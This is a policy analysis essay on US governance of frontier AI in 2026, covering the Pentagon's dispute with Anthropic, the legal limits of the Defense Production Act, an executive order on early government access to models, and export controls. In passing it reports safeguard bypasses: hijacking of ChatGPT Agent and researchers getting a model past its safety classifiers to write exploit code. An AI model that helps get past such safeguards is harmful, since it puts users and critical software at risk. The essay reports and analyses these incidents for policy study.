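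Companies do benefit from CAISI's work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the model could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. According to Loesel, many of the other leading labs also agreed on May 5, 2026, to make their models available before release.

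CAISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model, answer a question, fix a flaw or delay a release, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. Its tests measure only what a model can do, whereas Biden's survey also covered who held the weights and how the company guarded them. After January 2025, no federal official regularly required every large developer to report that information.

Loesel thinks that voluntary testing is enough and that compulsory review would be dangerous. If a lab needs the government's approval before it can earn revenue, he argues, officials can make that approval depend on whatever they like. They might begin by asking about safeguards against hacking and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where regulators turned a light registration requirement into a licensing system. The danger is real, but officials can put that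 kind of pressure on a lab without a licensing system. Ten weeks before Loesel wrote, the defense secretary had done so to Anthropic, using his department's position as a customer.

### The argument over "all lawful uses"

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been on good terms with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits that followed, describes their earlier relationship. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The department granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive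 cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets on their own.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

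Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons in his emails to the department. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that Congress hadn't considered when it wrote the existing laws, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to resolve the concern. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

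The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in either of the prohibited uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was about who decides which military uses are allowed. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could telephone for permission when they needed an exception. He took this to mean that the company wanted a say in military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. That is a fair reason to buy from another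 supplier, and nobody disputed the department's right to do so.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

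### What Title I could compel

Biden had relied on Title VII of the DPA. Section 705 of that title lets officials require a company to provide information, but the company still decides what to build and whom to serve. Title I lets the president make a company accept a contract it has turned down and put that work ahead of its other customers'. The maximum penalty for wilful refusal is the same under both titles.

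*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published it the day after the meeting and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, although the article concedes a good deal to the government.

Rozenshtein divides Title I into two kinds of power. Priority puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Compelled contracts and allocation let the government force new work on a company and control where goods and services go. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and have barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, describes its broad language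 as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Most cases then depend on whether the government can compel a company to supply something it doesn't make, or only redirect what it does make, and on whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have concluded that the government has the broader power. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it didn't.

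The easiest demand to defend would be priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sold it, with the company processing the military's requests first on the usual terms. Federal buyers regularly use this power, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. It would not have helped Hegseth, because Anthropic was already willing to sell on those terms.

He most likely wanted the same model without the two restrictions, and the law is unclear on this. Unless the department directs otherwise, Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product. The government could reply that the weights and capabilities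 are identical and only the contract changes. It could also use the allocation power, under which the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of that wording arguably favours the government.

Facts that came out later in the California case strengthen the government's argument. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department typed into the model. Supplying Claude without the limits would have taken no engineering, which makes it hard to call the result a different product. Anthropic's best answer is that software companies often sell identical code on different terms at different prices, and their customers regard these as different products.

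Removing a contract term doesn't change what a model will do, however. If Claude itself had refused to help select targets, the department would have needed Anthropic to retrain it. Rozenshtein considers retraining the hardest demand to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The court record supports him, showing that Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The government does have one textual argument, because the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology. A court might still invoke the major questions doctrine and ask for a clearer grant of power.

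The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that helps courts enforce their orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of those cases, saying that the government was seeking authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. But a judge might be just as reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

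Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. If a developer's choices in training are like an editor's choices about what to print, the government would be forcing Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, argues that the First Amendment protects such design choices. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. The case for protection is weak for a model that guides a drone, since its output is closer to conduct than to speech, and stronger for a model that declines to write something.

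Biden's 2023 order helps both sides. Because it used the DPA to question AI developers, Anthropic could hardly argue that the act doesn't reach AI at all. But the order only required developers to provide information, so it does not settle whether the president can dictate a model's terms or its training. Anthropic could also cite it under the major questions doctrine as evidence that the executive had never before claimed such a power over AI. The threat was politically awkward for the administration, because Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty overreach, and a year after Trump revoked it his defense secretary was threatening to use the same statute much more aggressively. A court would probably have given that inconsistency little weight, because a president may abandon a policy without conceding that it was unlawful.

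Hegseth never issued a DPA order. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic would respond to such an order by complying under protest to avoid the criminal penalties, then asking a court for a temporary restraining order within days. He also pointed out that a threat can work even if it would not hold up in court, provided the company believes it. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but on February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

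### The supply chain designation

On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. A formal letter followed on March 4. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received such a designation as of September 2026.

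Hegseth had gone from one threat to its opposite, since a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. He relied on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both challenges on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
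| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |
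| Still pending in autumn 2026 | The government's appeal against an earlier injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by military contractors, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a risk.

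The judge was scathing about the evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the department is running it. The government then dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. The judge noted that the department tests each model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss sabotage. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers.

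The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no need for a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department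 finds unreasonable.

The two statutes are worded differently enough that each ruling could be a correct reading of its own. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert". The factual dispute is harder to resolve. There is almost no evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model, but developers openly train their models to refuse some requests, and the department can't be sure that the next version will do everything the last one did. Anthropic is a risk only if the law covers open refusals as well as hidden sabotage, and on that reading so is every developer that trains its models to refuse military tasks. The government could then use a law about spies in the supply chain to bargain over a product's design, and nothing in the DPA debate suggests that Congress ever voted for that.

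The government's actions don't suggest much fear. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, and the company briefed officials at several agencies.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, while other agencies may use it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported after the first rulings in April that defense contractors could also use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Judge Lin's August decision made that permanent unless a higher court reverses it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made clear that even her first injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The company had estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

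On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

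## The June 2026 order on early government access to frontier models

By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration, which had repealed Biden's reporting requirement, wanted to examine the most capable models before their developers released them. Officials had changed their minds because of the hacking skill of one Anthropic model. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a few weeks earlier.

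### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

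Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws, through its Project Glasswing programme. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. By June 2, when it added about 150 organisations, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

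British government testers largely confirmed the company's claim that its model was dangerously good at hacking, a claim it had commercial reasons to make. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The testers estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

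Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates Mythos's skill at finding flaws from its skill at exploiting them, which Anthropic had praised together. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months). The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Earlier models were already good at it, and the surge in discoveries that spring may have come partly from the money Glasswing spent on searching. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

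The case for giving defenders early access depends mostly on models' ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, for which the evidence is strong. If a model can do this quickly, software makers have less time to issue a fix.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), the White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had performed almost as well in British tests, did not get the same scrutiny.

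### The order that Trump did not sign

Officials disagreed about what should replace these improvised controls. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that some wanted compulsory vetting of every new model, while others wanted to make vetting a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. His suggestion drew a public rebuke from the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

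Under the draft order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. He said he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

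David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his influence, had phoned the president to object. He argued that voluntary review would in practice be a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Accounts differ on the role others played. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that they helped persuade the White House. Musk and Meta said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft, although companies had also pressed to cut the 90 days to 14.

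The president's supporters were split too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies had just urged him to require government testing and approval of powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87 percent of Republican voters said the government should be able to block a model that threatened national security.

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it on June 2 without a ceremony. The leaked May text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is almost identical to the final one, although early reports described it as stricter. The only important change was from 90 days to 30. Sacks had pushed for the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing,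 a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The May draft already contained that clause word for word, so its absence can't have been why Trump refused to sign.

### What the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own cyber defenses. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 covers oversight of AI developers.

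Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Measuring a model's capabilities is a closer gauge of danger than counting the arithmetic operations used to train it, but officials can do so only once there is a model to test. The measure also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but wrote poor attack software would fall outside the order.

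Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot comment on them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. But some secrecy makes sense, because a published test would show foreign states which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials but doesn't need their agreement. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold, but Ropes & Gray and other commentators take it to also cover the decision on whether each model meets that threshold. In practice the difference is small, since whoever sets a secret threshold can largely decide which models cross it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent" that would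 let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

Section 3(b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework, which officials have not published. A developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model. The public may get it much later, though many press reports described the period as 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the wording.

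If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had access from March 8, 30 days before the launch of Glasswing, or from January 7 under the May draft. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch, so both dates would actually have been earlier.

Anthropic had launched Glasswing as its own programme, whereas under the order developers and officials would select trusted partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' exclusive access may last. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that a developer and the government could restrict a model to these partners indefinitely. That is possible, but a developer that has spent billions on training usually wants to sell to everyone, and the order gives officials no means to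 stop it from doing so.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The order also does not specify what should happen if testers find something alarming, and the developer has no duty to fix it or postpone the release.

### An order without a statute

Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a stock phrase, and cited no specific law. A president can tell the NSA to design a test without one, but the *Youngstown* case established that he needs one to make a private company hand over its model. The order therefore couldn't have created a mandatory system even without section 3(c). Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

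Section 3(c) therefore protects companies less than it seems to. It stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, which does not contain one. Officials can still use other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. The DPA and the export control laws remained available after June 2, and later that month the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

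A company couldn't sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order, like most, creates no rights against the government. If officials made participation compulsory, the company would have to argue that they had exceeded their powers under a statute or the Constitution.

Without a statute behind it, the order also gives companies' confidential information weaker protection. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden's order relied on, makes it a crime for officials to disclose what a company reports in confidence. Trump's order provides for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and leaves the details to the framework. The general federal law against officials leaking trade secrets still applies, but a developer would have to negotiate any further protection.

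| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published thresholds: mainly 10²⁶ operations in training, or a very large computing cluster | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, section 705 | No named statute; the company's consent |
| What the company gives | Reports on training plans, ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
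| Who receives it | Commerce Department | "The Federal Government"; Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the framework |
| Secrecy | Public criteria; confidential answers, with criminal penalties for officials who leak them | Secret criteria; confidentiality terms left to the framework |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None |

Biden's officials would have known what a lab planned to build and how it guarded the result, but they would have had to rely on the lab's account of what the model could do. Trump's officials can test the model themselves, but only after the lab has built it, and the order doesn't require the lab to disclose its security measures. A government would need both its own test results and the labs' disclosures to understand frontier models and keep them from foreign states. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of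 the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### The memorandum of June 5

The government addressed protection from theft mainly in a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump signed it three days after the order, replacing Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Most of it is about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, but Section 4(c) gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

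The help on offer matches much of what RAND's researchers thought private labs would need. It may include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, stronger physical and digital protection for data centers, and security research that companies can't do alone. Agencies may also give labs technical support similar to what defense contractors get. Help with vetting could matter most, because vetting is what labs are least able to do themselves.

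The memorandum sets no minimum standard for the labs, though, and provides no new money. The partnerships are voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. A lab that finds two-person access rules too slow for its researchers can accept the threat briefings and decline the rest. The memorandum calls for baseline security practices within 120 days, but these cover the national security agencies' AI systems, not the labs that supply them.

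The memorandum is firmer with companies that sell to the government. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. These requirements turned the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic into a general rule, and they give developers with federal customers another reason to stay on good terms with those customers.

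### Copies, test results and partners

Early access and protection from theft can support each other. The NSA is involved in both, and testing a model's capabilities shows how much damage a thief could do with it. Officials could use the benchmark to decide which labs need the most help with security. But neither document requires developers to improve security based on the test. If the NSA designated a model as a covered frontier model and learned that its weights were on poorly protected servers, the developer would still have no duty to move them.

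Testing can also make theft easier. The order refers to "access", which could mean sending questions to the developer's servers or running a copy of the model on the government's own. If the NSA uses the developer's servers, the weights stay where they are, but the developer could see the NSA's questions, which may draw on secret attack methods, so the agency would probably prefer its own copy. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official told reporters that the government now felt ready for companies to "just give us your tool", without the hand-holding of earlier tests.

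A copy of a model on a government network gives foreign spies a second place to try to steal it, and Mythos reportedly found flaws in such networks. The memorandum adds to the risk by directing agencies to set up exchanges for sharing data and models across several secure networks.

The test results would be worth stealing even without the model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems may attract attackers. A foreign intelligence service could use test scores to decide which lab to steal from first. The clearinghouse's list of unrepaired flaws might be even more useful, because a thief could exploit them without having any of the models.

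Partners are a further weak point. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos, despite its restricted release, on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. They reportedly kept using it, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). No one reported a theft of weights, and a developer can shut out an intruder who only has access over the internet.

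The risk grows with the number of partners. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

50 partners: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

200 partners: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June. More partners can repair more software, which may justify the risk of a leak, but that risk is a reason to give partners only supervised access and never the weights.

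In May, an industry source asked Axios whether a developer that had given the US government early access to a model could also share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The signed order doesn't settle this. If the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have to wait up to 30 days for a model that it would previously have tested alongside the Americans.

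### Is a voluntary scheme enough?

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, defended the order when it seemed dead. They called it about as modest as a federal response could be, and argued that killing it would not get the government out of AI. Officials would keep making demands privately, case by case, an arrangement that the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". They warned that after a serious AI-enabled attack, officials would improvise something harsher. The handling of Mythos supports their argument, since the White House had reportedly restricted one company's model without any published rule, time limit or test.

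They accept that the scheme has drawbacks. A lab that participates may release its model later than one that doesn't, and the testers may not keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six reviews under way at any time if each took a full 90 days, and about two with a 30-day limit. The shorter period therefore reduces the burden on both testers and companies, but makes each review less thorough.

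Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, so the developers of the most capable models seemed likely to take part at first. The order's weakness is that they can stop taking part, and a lab in a close race has the most reason to skip the review when its new model is far ahead of its rivals'. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible gaps: major developers might decline, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

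Even with wider participation, the order would also not cover powerful models that a lab uses only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, and these models have no such date, so the lab need not tell anyone that they exist. Yet their weights might be the ones a foreign state most wants. Biden's reporting duty would have covered such models from the planning stage, provided that they crossed the computing threshold.

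Sacks objected from the opposite direction, and several law firms saw some merit in his objection. Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out faces no penalty but may do worse in bidding for contracts or in the selection of trusted partners. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had already shown developers what could happen if they refused an official request.

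Just Security also warns about the companies' enthusiasm. The largest developers will help design the framework and choose who gets early access, which could strengthen their position against smaller rivals. OpenAI was already planning to lobby for mandatory evaluations.

The order makes compulsory licensing easier to build because it creates the test, the threshold and a group of officials experienced in applying them. Congress would only have to require developers to submit their models and give the government the power to refuse approval. But that would take a public vote, and a later president acting without Congress would still need a statute that allowed it. Informal pressure requires neither a vote nor a statute, and officials were already applying it to Anthropic before the order that Sacks opposed existed.

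## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

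### From launch to lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing software. Fable 5 went on general sale. Its protection against misuse depended heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests about hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

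Within three days the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

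Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. The letter also threatened prosecution, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

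The letter applied by nationality as well as by location, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users who appeared to be connecting from abroad. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the letter covered a French student in Boston as well as a user in Paris. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check their nationality as they used it. The letter took effect immediately, and the company disabled both models worldwide the same day. Its older models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the new models.

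Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released its newest models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both Anthropic models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

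By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The cost is that Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also published four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers.
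- Anthropic will investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2 order set up.
- It will create teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

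None of the four contains a specific promise to protect the models' weights. Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on June 12, when the company and the government had no common way to rate the severity of the reported bypass.

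Some of the commitments extend nearly two years of cooperation, which is how Anthropic presents all of them. But Anthropic published them on the day the controls ended, and Lutnick's June 26 letter had listed the company's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" alongside the progress it had made. The June 2 order invited companies to offer early access, and Anthropic promised it at a time when it needed Commerce's permission to sell its best product.

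At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that companies now know that if they don't follow the order's voluntary route, the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," according to S&P Global (2026).

### Two accounts of the bypass

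David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly explained the administration's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

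The worry behind this account is serious. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only the safeguards keep those skills from the public. If Amazon's researchers could get past the outer edge of the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service with more time might get past the rest. It wouldn't report what it found, so officials who waited for proof of harm would be acting after an attack.

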